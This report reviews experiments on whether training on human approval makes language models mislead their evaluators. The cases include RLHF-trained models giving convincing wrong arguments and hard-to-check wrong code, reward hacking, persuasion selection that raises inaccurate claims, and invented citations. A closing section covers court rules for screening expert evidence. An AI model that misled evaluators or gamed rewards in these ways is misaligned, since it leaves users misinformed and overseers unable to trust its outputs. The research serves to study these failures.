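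The trained model also quoted real text selectively. When asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens, both versions of the model wrongly chose aliens and quoted fragments of the story. Evaluators thought the original model's fragment did not support its answer but accepted the trained model's. GopherCite's requirement that quotations match the page word for word would have blocked the invented statistics, but not the selective quotation.

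Some of the improvement was in the arguments themselves. The original model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. The trained model argued consistently for its answer and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the supplied tests and the original's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the original's mistake. The trained model's wrong programs also contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests.

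Wen and colleagues tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Such probes work almost perfectly on a model that researchers have deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger phrase, but the probe did little better than chance on the programming model from this experiment.

### Rewarding correctness instead

To check that the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded correctness instead. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the answers to 160 of the 250 questions.

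Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False approval increased much less than in the main experiment. On the reading questions, training did not reward the model for improving its arguments, so they remained unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming tasks, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

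This comparison changes the reward but keeps the task and training method the same, so it suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce more convincing errors. It also shows how approval can mislead, since a developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models that had learned to persuade over those that had learned to answer correctly.

### What the reward model could see

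Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment but found problems when they ran its code. They describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

The most serious problem is that neither reward model in the reading task received the passage. Their inputs were the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not check it against the passage. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the paper does not discuss the omission.

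The model in training also saw little of each passage, because the code cut passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. When they repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Since it usually could not work out the right answer, it could raise its reward mainly by writing better arguments.

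Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators have no time to check long documents. They also pointed out that human judges in the project that supplied their task-specific data had not seen the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

Like the reward model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, GopherCite's was not given the rest of the source page, so it is realistic for a reward model to work from incomplete evidence. But GopherCite's quotations were always genuine. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward model could not tell real quotations from invented ones, and the model in training usually had too little text to find a real one that settled the question.

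Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, revised the reward model's instructions and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They also tested the newer model and prompts with the passages again shortened or missing. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in the original entirely to the missing text, but this result does not support that explanation, because the choice of model or prompts must also have mattered.

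The repaired experiment does not show whether the model became more persuasive, because Chandna and colleagues did not recruit human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. The researchers also did not rerun the version with the task-specific reward, although they expect the same problems there.

The programming result holds up better. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. However, this task is the least similar to training on cited answers, because it involved no quotations and the reward came from a rule that imitated human checking, not from people's ratings.

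The two papers suggest that training can make errors more convincing when the model cannot find the right answer and the reward cannot check the answer it gives. They provide little evidence about how large the effect would be for an agent with good search and a reward model that reads the sources. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say the problem has already occurred in production systems trained on user feedback, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens when developers train on paid annotators' judgments.

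### Training for persuasion itself

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rewarded persuasion openly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They told language models to argue for a position on a British political issue in conversations with people recruited online. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Across three experiments, 76,977 people took part.

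One experiment tested two ways of making openly available Llama models more persuasive:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment.
- **Reward modelling.** A version of GPT-4o learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This is best-of-n selection with predicted persuasion as the score.

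GPT-4o extracted the factual claims from each conversation, and a version with web search rated their accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
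| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Selection with the reward model therefore made the conversations more persuasive and less accurate. This is direct evidence that selection can reduce accuracy, as the strong conclusion requires, but the reduction was small.

Selection also added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation, a change that the share of accurate claims does not show. Across all the experiments, a conversation contained about 5.6 claims, of which roughly 81% were accurate. If those figures applied here, the listener would have heard about 0.8 more accurate claims and 0.4 more inaccurate ones per conversation after selection.

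The fine-tuning result is surprising because the training conversations had also been chosen for their persuasiveness. One possible explanation is that many of them came from stronger models. Among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way for ordinary conversation, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Choosing the most persuasive conversations from a mix of models may therefore have favoured the more accurate models. The reward model, by contrast, was used to choose among replies from a single model. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this explanation.

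Reward modelling had less effect on commercial models, raising persuasion by about 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because those models write more consistent replies, which leaves less variation to select from.

Two versions of GPT-4o with different training differed much more. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had not trained either version for this experiment, so ordinary product development can apparently change both persuasiveness and accuracy. But OpenAI has not published the details of that training, so the difference cannot be traced to ratings from users or anyone else.

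Throughout the political experiment, the models had instructions to change people's minds, and the reward did not penalize false claims. GopherCite's raters, however, had to reject answers they knew to be false, and deciding whether an answer was convincing did not require them to change a political opinion. The accuracy lost in the political experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how much would be lost by training on ratings of evidence.

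### The number of claims as a cue

The political experiments also help explain why accuracy fell. Hackenburg and colleagues put eight different strategies in the models' instructions, and the most persuasive was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. With this strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others, but a smaller share of the claims were accurate (62% compared with 78%).

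The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points but it did not become more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others.

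*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The study did not train the models. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. With only 13 groups, the gap between those figures is uncertain, but there is no sign that accuracy made claims more persuasive.

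To test whether volume gave AI its advantage, the researchers limited some AI persuaders to messages about as long as the debaters' and delayed their replies to match human writing speed. The AI's claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Because the messages were also shorter and slower, this doesn't prove that the number of claims alone made the difference.

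Participants hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

This evidence suggests that making many claims works as a persuasive cue, at least in political conversations. Being swayed by it could still be partly reasonable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that each claim might add a little to the case, or that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that matters to the listener. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. All three would tend to make a reward model favour answers with more claims. If raters notice false claims as rarely as these participants did, their ratings would do little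 to offset that preference.

### Sparrow became more accurate

Sparrow's developers rated 63% of its replies in ordinary conversations as fully true, compared with 44% for a prompted model without search. They collected 100 conversations with each system and checked the replies against outside sources, ignoring the evidence shown with the replies and leaving out those they were unsure about.

The people who had held the conversations also trusted Sparrow more, rating it trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for the other system. Accuracy rose by 19 points and trust by 15. These averages give no sign that trust rose more than accuracy, but they do not show whether people trusted Sparrow when it was wrong.

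We cannot tell from these results whether the ratings made Sparrow more accurate, because the two systems differed in search, training and answer selection. The comparison lacks a third system with search but none of the training. If such a system had scored 50%, the ratings could have accounted for 13 of the 19 points, but if it had scored 70%, the changes other than search would have made Sparrow less accurate.

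When Glaese and colleagues measured approval, they included a system with search but no training, which scored 17 points below Sparrow. Choosing the best of eight replies, without any fine-tuning, recovered 10 of those points. Training and selection increased approval, but measuring how much they helped accuracy would require similar comparisons for correctness.

In other tests in the same paper, Glaese and colleagues looked for differences in accuracy across trivia questions about different groups of people. Giving the model evidence had the largest effects, so search probably accounts for a good part of Sparrow's improvement.

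Another test used short descriptions of people that left out the information needed to answer a question about them, so the right reply was "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model gave stereotyped answers more often, and Glaese and colleagues' analysis suggests this was largely because it declined to answer less often. Training therefore seems to have reduced accuracy on these questions. The reward combined raters' preferences with rules about harmful content, so the result does not show which was responsible.

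### What each experiment rewarded and measured

None of these experiments trained an agent on lay ratings of cited evidence, kept everything else the same, and then measured both approval and truth. They also measured different things, so the sizes of the changes in the table are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | What the training rewarded | Approval or persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
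| Wen and colleagues, reading | Predicted human approval, from two reward models | Approval +6.0 and +9.4 points; false approval +24.1 and +23.5 | Almost unchanged |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Passing two easy tests | Approval +14.3 points; false approval +18.3 | Almost unchanged |
| Wen and colleagues, both tasks | Correctness | Approval rose slightly or fell | Rose |
| Chandna and colleagues, reading | Score from a general reward model that saw the full passage | Not measured in people | 49% → 72% |
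| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), selection | Predicted change in the listener's opinion | Persuasion +2.32 points | Accurate claims −2.22 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), fine-tuning | Imitating the most persuasive conversations | No significant change | Accurate claims +4.89 points |
| Glaese and colleagues, Sparrow compared with a prompted model without search | Raters' preferences and following rules | Conversations rated trustworthy: 54% → 69% | Replies rated true: 44% → 63% |

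## Are invented citations learned from the reward?

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist. If training rewards models for looking well sourced, it should lead them to invent some citations. GopherCite could quote only real pages, but a model that writes its own references can invent them.

### Ignorance or incentive

A model may invent a citation because it does not remember a suitable work and cannot look one up, so it writes the most plausible substitute. If so, invented citations should be most common on obscure subjects, and better models and search should reduce them. Early results fit this explanation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a test on 42 topics in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Later researchers found that references became less reliable as questions became more specialised.

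Training may instead have rewarded answers for looking sourced. A rater who does not look up a reference gives an invented one as much credit as a real one, and even specialists often miss invented references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that a software scan found invented citations in 50 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, none of which the peer reviewers had flagged. If this explanation is right, the model should invent more citations as training continues, even if its knowledge stays the same.

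The two explanations are compatible, and Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing combines them.

### Nine hundred questions

Naboulsi tried to separate the explanations, and registered the predictions before querying any model. The questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research, with 300 of each kind:

- **Known works.** The right citation is real and widely cited, so a competent model should be able to give it.
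- **Obscure works.** The right citation is real, but only 2 to 49 later works cite it, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it.
- **No correct citation.** Naboulsi wrote these questions so that no real work answers them, and searched several databases to make sure.

A model working from memory can rarely give a real citation for an obscure work, and never for the third kind of question. Naboulsi reasoned that if ignorance alone caused invented citations, models would treat the two kinds alike, and that if the reward caused them, training would increase them most for obscure works, where an honest answer is possible but hard to give.

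The experiment used three openly available models, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each at four stages of training. The first stage is the base model, which has only learned to predict text. The later stages are supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a final stage that produces the released version. "Post-trained" refers to models from any of these three later stages.

Each of these 12 versions answered every question under four prompts, without web search. The first prompt was the question alone. The second also asked for at least two academic citations. The third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for at least three detailed paragraphs but didn't mention sources. Naboulsi then estimated how often an answer contained at least one invented citation.

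### Asking for sources

Asking for citations raised that share from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models. Asking only for a longer answer raised it to about 45%, so length accounts for only part of the increase. A model has the same knowledge whichever prompt it receives, so a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain why it invents so much more when asked for sources. Across all 12 versions, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% with the question alone to 32% when the prompt allowed for uncertainty.

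However, better instruction-following could also explain the increase. A model that follows a request for two citations but cannot check whether they exist will invent some, even if no rater rewarded it for appearing to have sources. The prompt about length does not rule this out. Answers also averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for them and 0.87 when it did not, so part of the increase comes from having more chances to include an invented one.

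To find out what a careless reward would favour, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number, format and plausible-looking author names. The features did not include whether a citation was real. On answers from a model family that was not in its training data, the preference model chose the post-trained model's answer over the base model's 86% of the time.

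That preference came almost entirely from the number of citations. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, it fell to 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were tied, so convincing-looking details added little. Search Arena's users also favoured answers with more citations, which makes a reward for quantity realistic. However, this preference model was a stand-in for the rewards that developers use.

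### What counts against the reward

Naboulsi's main prediction about training was that invented citations would increase more steeply on obscure works than on known ones, and it failed. On obscure works, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions. But it rose about as steeply on known works, and the small difference could easily be chance.

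The reward could still explain an increase in invented citations across all subjects. A rater who never looks up citations would approve an invented one on any subject, so training on that rater's judgments could increase inventions everywhere. But the same increase would follow if training had simply taught models to write citations.

The timing is a more serious problem. The table compares each model's odds of inventing a citation with those of the base models. It also shows how often each model cited anything, averaged over the four prompts.

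| Training stage | Odds of an invented citation (base = 1) | Answers with any citation: 8B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 21% | 5% | 19% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.0 | 62% | 55% | 67% |
| Preference training | 17.1 | 80% | 76% | 84% |
| Final version | 17.0 | 80% | 76% | 84% |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. At that stage the model imitates examples, and nobody scores the answers it writes. Raters can still influence the model by choosing the examples, as contractors did for GopherCite, but Naboulsi did not examine where the examples came from. Preference training may have added to the increase, although the uncertainty ranges for the two stages overlap.

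The table also shows that base models rarely cite anything, so their low rate of invented citations is not evidence of caution. When asked for citations, they mostly stopped giving any. Training may have taught models to produce citations in general, with invented ones as a by-product.

### Three more models

After seeing the first results, Naboulsi found that the experiment had covered only 12 of the 23 versions in the registered plan. With those 12, it had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size on obscure works. Naboulsi set a rule for adding versions before collecting their answers, then added three more from the plan, which raised the chance to 83%.

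The prediction failed again. This time the increase was slightly less steep on obscure works than on known ones, and the data are consistent with at most a tiny effect in the predicted direction. The chance of detecting the effect was still only 69% under the stricter threshold Naboulsi had set to account for testing several predictions at once.

Asking for citations again raised the rate of invented citations in post-trained models, from 35.2% to 74.9%. But one of the new models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, while the rates of the other three base models fell. Naboulsi does not know why, but a model released as "base" may already tend to invent more citations when asked for them.

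The results may also not apply to commercial models. In an earlier pilot with one small commercial model, asking for a longer answer increased inventions more than asking for citations did.

### How well the checks worked

Naboulsi first looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, then had an AI judge with web search examine those the databases could not confirm. When Naboulsi checked 20 citations the databases had confirmed, eight were invented, so the judge re-examined 6,852 more that could have changed the results. Without this correction, asking for citations raised inventions from 31.7% to 57.2%, a smaller increase than with it but still a large one.

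On 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the process caught 78% of the invented ones, and 78% of the citations it labelled as invented were in fact invented. The judge also became stricter partway through, labelling 37% of the first 16,500 citations as invented and about 49% of the rest, although the mix of questions and models had hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift distorted the comparison between training stages, but tests of its effect on the comparison between prompts gave mixed results.

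Only one person labelled the citations, and it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed. The exact percentages are uncertain, so they may be somewhat off, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 34% and 74%.

### Newer models and search

Models from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how often they invent citations. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 13 models without web search invented between 14% and 95% of their citations.

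*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reference as fabricated if its title cannot be found. The rate was 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and 78.6% and 89.2% for two open models from OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2% of all responses, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. A model that lacks the knowledge can therefore decline instead of inventing a reference, though almost all the other models rarely did.

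A reference can have a real title but the wrong authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 each cited findable works in roughly 77% of responses. Among those, Opus 4.6 named the right authors 79% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 29%.

Newer models can also invent more citations because they cite more overall. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested open models without internet access and found that those released in 2026 cited far more than their 2025 predecessors and gave more fake citations per answer, even where the share of fakes had not risen. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that reinforcement learning with search tools taught the models to cite, and that they keep doing so when the tools are missing. If they are right, a reward that encouraged real citations during training could still have caused invented ones later.

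Search reduces invented citations but does not eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten search systems from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so they probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real pages.

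Two deep research agents together apparently invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the simpler search systems. Google's agent cited 113 addresses per question and apparently invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's cited 41 and apparently invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not check this.

Legal research tools search large collections of cases and legal guidance, and their makers have advertised them as avoiding invented citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that three such tools "hallucinated" in 17% to 33% of answers in spring 2024. That figure includes any answer with a false statement or a source that does not support the claim, so the share with an invented case was probably much lower. For example, LexisNexis's tool cited a real case by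 a different judge when asked about a fictional judge's opinions. Naboulsi overinterprets the 17–33% range by using it as evidence that fabricated citations persist even when tools can search.

The companies have since replaced or updated these products, but errors continue. In April 2026, a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer CoCounsel tool, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

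Some experimental evidence indicates that access to sources helps. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those who used a tool that searched legal sources made about as many such errors as students without AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without search made more. This supports the knowledge explanation but does not show why a model without sources invents them instead of declining.

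### Changing only the reward

None of these studies includes the experiment Naboulsi calls for, in which only the reward changes during training. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) proposes a similar experiment for a related problem, in which models reach correct answers by guessing and checking instead of working them out.

Researchers could train three copies of the same model on the same questions with the same algorithm. All three would earn the same reward for helpfulness and following instructions. The first copy would also earn credit for every citation, the second only for citations to sources that exist, and the third would earn nothing extra for citing.

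If the first copy invented more citations than the third, the reward for looking sourced would be the cause. The reward for following instructions could not explain the difference, because both copies would have received it. If they invented citations equally often, the reward for looking sourced would not be needed to explain the problem. A low rate in the second copy would be useful to developers but would not settle the question, since a reward can suppress invented citations even if something else caused them. Researchers would also need to report the number of invented citations per answer and the share of citations that were invented, because the first copy might simply cite more.

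The second copy's reward is feasible. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, reports in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that an agent built on GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation in its test. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool to check their own links, the share of broken links fell below 1%, although the tool could not classify 10–20% of links.

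A model without search would have to learn from the reward when to leave a citation out, and there is some evidence that it could. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activity of the final 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. Given one real and one invented citation, the classifier would identify the invented one about 89% of the time. This suggests that the model's activity differs between the two in some way that training could use. But the classifier may be detecting something other than falsehood, and one trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance.

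Most of the increase in Naboulsi's experiment came with supervised fine-tuning, so that stage needs its own comparison. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on answers with genuine citations and another on the same answers with the citations removed. If the first copy then invented citations for unfamiliar works, imitation alone would be enough to start the behavior, without any approval from raters.

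## How courts decide whether expert evidence may be heard

Courts try not to make jurors take expert evidence on trust, as a rater must do with a citation they cannot look up. Before an expert testifies, the judge decides whether the expert's method is reliable and whether it is relevant to a question in the case. If the judge admits the testimony, the jury decides how much of it to believe. Lawyers call the judge's decision one of admissibility and the jury's one of weight.

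A judge can admit an expert's testimony without agreeing with the expert's conclusion. If two experts use reliable methods but still disagree, the jury hears both. Lawyers can then challenge the testimony through cross-examination, the courts' second safeguard.

Mock jurors often missed a confound or a biased experimenter even when they remembered the relevant fact, which is a good reason to have a judge check the method. But screening helps only if judges check methods better than jurors do. It could also do harm if jurors take a judge's decision to let them hear the evidence as a recommendation to believe it.

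### From general acceptance to reliability

The oldest American test comes from a murder case, *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye wanted an expert to testify about an early lie detector, which relied on changes in blood pressure. A federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal to allow the testimony. It held that the principle behind an expert's testimony must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that physiologists and psychologists did not yet accept the principle behind the lie detector.

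Under *Frye*, a judge needs to know only whether specialists generally accept a method and doesn't have to decide whether they are right. A sound new method therefore has to wait for acceptance. An unsound method can also pass if the judge treats the people who practice it as the relevant field. Bite-mark examiners, for example, generally accept bite-mark comparison. Several states, including New York and California, still use versions of this test.

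The Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on test-tube and animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier human studies. The lower courts excluded their testimony because it did not meet the general acceptance test.

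The Supreme Court held that the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, in force since 1975, did not contain the *Frye* test. Judges had to assess the expert's reasoning themselves, and the Court suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it for publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether there are standards for applying it
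- whether specialists generally accept it

None of the five factors is decisive. The first draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show it to be wrong. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that he did not know what falsifiability meant here and suspected that some trial judges wouldn't either.

The testimony must also fit the question. In the Court's example, evidence about the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not, without further evidence, whether a full moon made someone behave irrationally.

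When the Bendectin case went back to the appeals court, the judges applied the new test and excluded the families' experts again.

### The gap between data and opinion

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, the same chemicals as in Cooper and colleagues' mock trial. His experts cited research in which infant mice developed tumours after large doses of PCBs. But Joiner was an adult whose exposure had been far smaller, and the mice had a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. In one, the researchers found extra lung cancer deaths but declined to conclude that PCBs had caused them. Another concerned workers exposed to mineral oil and did not mention PCBs.

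Each of these studies could be sound and still fail to support the experts' opinion. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude testimony if there is "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". In *Daubert*, the Court had told judges to examine experts' methods, not their conclusions, but it now acknowledged that the two are not entirely separate.

*Joiner* also requires appeals courts to defer to the trial judge unless the judge abused their discretion. Two judges can therefore rule differently on the same method, and both rulings can stand.

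In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a minivan's tyre had blown out and a passenger had died. The family's expert, a tyre analyst who relied on inspection and experience, blamed a defect whenever a tyre showed fewer than two of four signs of under-inflation or overloading. This tyre showed some of the signs, but he judged them too slight to count. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony, and held that judges must check all expert testimony, including testimony based on practical skill. A judge can choose which of the *Daubert* considerations are useful in a given case. The expert must be as rigorous in court as a good practitioner would be at work.

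### The burden of proof

The federal judiciary wrote much of this case law into Rule 702 in 2000 and amended the rule again in December 2023. Under the current text, the party offering an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods
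4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case

The amendment changed few words (Trial Magazine, 2025). The burden had always been on the party offering the expert (Cruz, 2023, *Federal Rule of Evidence 702*), but courts had not always applied it. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had treated these requirements as questions of weight. A judge who doubted an expert's data could admit the testimony anyway and let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

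The burden of proof matters most when nobody has tested a method. If the party offering the evidence must prove the method reliable, the lack of research counts against admission, whereas it would count in favour if the opponent had to prove the method unreliable.

The fourth requirement used to be that the expert had applied the method reliably. It now covers the opinion itself, so a conclusion that goes further than the method allows is harder to defend. According to an analysis on JD Supra, the committee's note to the amendment warns forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty when their methods are subjective.

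### How England differs

England and Wales have no statutory equivalent of Rule 702, and judges in criminal trials apply principles from earlier cases. An expert may testify on matters outside the jury's ordinary knowledge if the expert is qualified and the evidence has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), the Court of Appeal let juries hear experts' opinions about mixed DNA samples, although the experts could not give statistical probabilities for those opinions. A judge who put much weight on *Daubert*'s error-rate question might have excluded them.

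In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed a statutory reliability test for expert evidence. The government declined to legislate, partly because it was unsure what the extra hearings would cost. The judiciary instead added many of the proposed criteria to its procedural guidance in 2014. English judges can now consider the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty and whether other specialists have reviewed the material, much as American judges do.

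English rules put more emphasis on the expert's loyalties. An expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the party paying them. English civil trials almost never have juries, so the judge who decides whether to admit the evidence usually also decides how much to believe it.

### Measuring errors against known answers

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider error rates, but nobody had measured the error rates of many forensic methods. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of leading American scientists and engineers, reviewed more than 2,000 papers on the subject. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), covers methods for deciding whether two samples, such as fingerprints, bite marks or marks on bullets, came from the same source.

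The council distinguished "foundational validity", whether research has shown that a method works and how accurate it is, from "validity as applied", whether an examiner used the method properly in a particular case. These correspond roughly to the third and fourth requirements of Rule 702. In the council's view, experience cannot substitute for foundational validity. Even a conviction does not confirm a match if the jury relied on that match to convict.

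Many of these methods depend on an examiner's judgment. PCAST explained in an addendum that the only way to establish the accuracy of such a method is to measure how often examiners get the right answer. In a "black-box test", researchers who know the true source of each sample give the samples to examiners and count the mistakes. The researchers do not need to understand how the examiners reach their conclusions.

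There were two suitable tests of fingerprint comparison. In the larger, published in 2011 by FBI researchers and others, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. In 4,083 usable comparisons of prints from different people, they wrongly declared six matches and called 455 comparisons inconclusive. The smaller test came from the Miami-Dade police laboratory. The council left out inconclusive comparisons when it calculated false-match rates. It also calculated an upper limit, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the results.

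| Test | False matches among conclusive comparisons | Estimated rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without possible clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

The council accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid. Temple Law School's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics* quotes the council's warning that false matches are probably more common than many jurors would expect from old claims that the method is infallible. The council did not find bite-mark comparison foundationally valid.

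Prosecutors and examiners objected. Benjamin Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, argues that accredited laboratories have checks to catch individual mistakes, so studies without those checks overstate the error rate in practice. The FBI test supports him. No two examiners made a false match on the same pair, so an independent second opinion would have caught all six errors. But a second examiner who already knows the first one's conclusion is not independent. The participants were also volunteers who knew they were being tested, which could have made them more careful than usual.

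Kaminar also argues that the council missed a calculation error in one fingerprint study, and that the tests measure the error rate of the examiners who took part, not of the method. The second argument is weaker when a method depends on judgment, because such a method is only as accurate as the people using it. But an average rate may still be wrong for a particular examiner, who might be much better or worse than the participants.

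Firearms examiners complained that the council had ignored most of their research. In many of those earlier studies, every bullet had a matching gun among the options, so an examiner could find some answers by elimination. In real cases, the matching gun may not be among the options. In the one study the council considered suitable, examiners made 22 false matches among 1,443 conclusive comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns, or 1 in 66. Including another 735 inconclusive comparisons would have lowered the rate to 1 in 99. Both figures are correct, but an examiner can lower the second by calling hard comparisons inconclusive.

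### Whether judges can tell good research from bad

Judges had admitted many of these methods for decades. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* warns that no reliable data exist for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that American courts have admitted.

One reason may be that judges have little scientific training. Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges, who overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers. But only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% error rates, so Rehnquist's suspicion had been reasonable. The judges gave more weight to general acceptance, the consideration that takes the least scientific knowledge to apply.

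In a 2000 study of 144 Florida judges, Kovera and McAuliff found that neither the quality of an expert's research nor peer review affected the judges' decisions to admit it. Each judge read about a hostile-workplace case much like the one later given to mock jurors. The expert's study was either sound or had one of the same three flaws, and the researchers also varied whether it had been peer reviewed.

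Mock jurors in similar experiments did give lower ratings to research without a control group. That doesn't show that jurors are better than judges, because admitting a study is different from rating it, and a judge may exclude it for other reasons. But the experiment provides no evidence that judges would have excluded the flawed research before jurors had to assess it.

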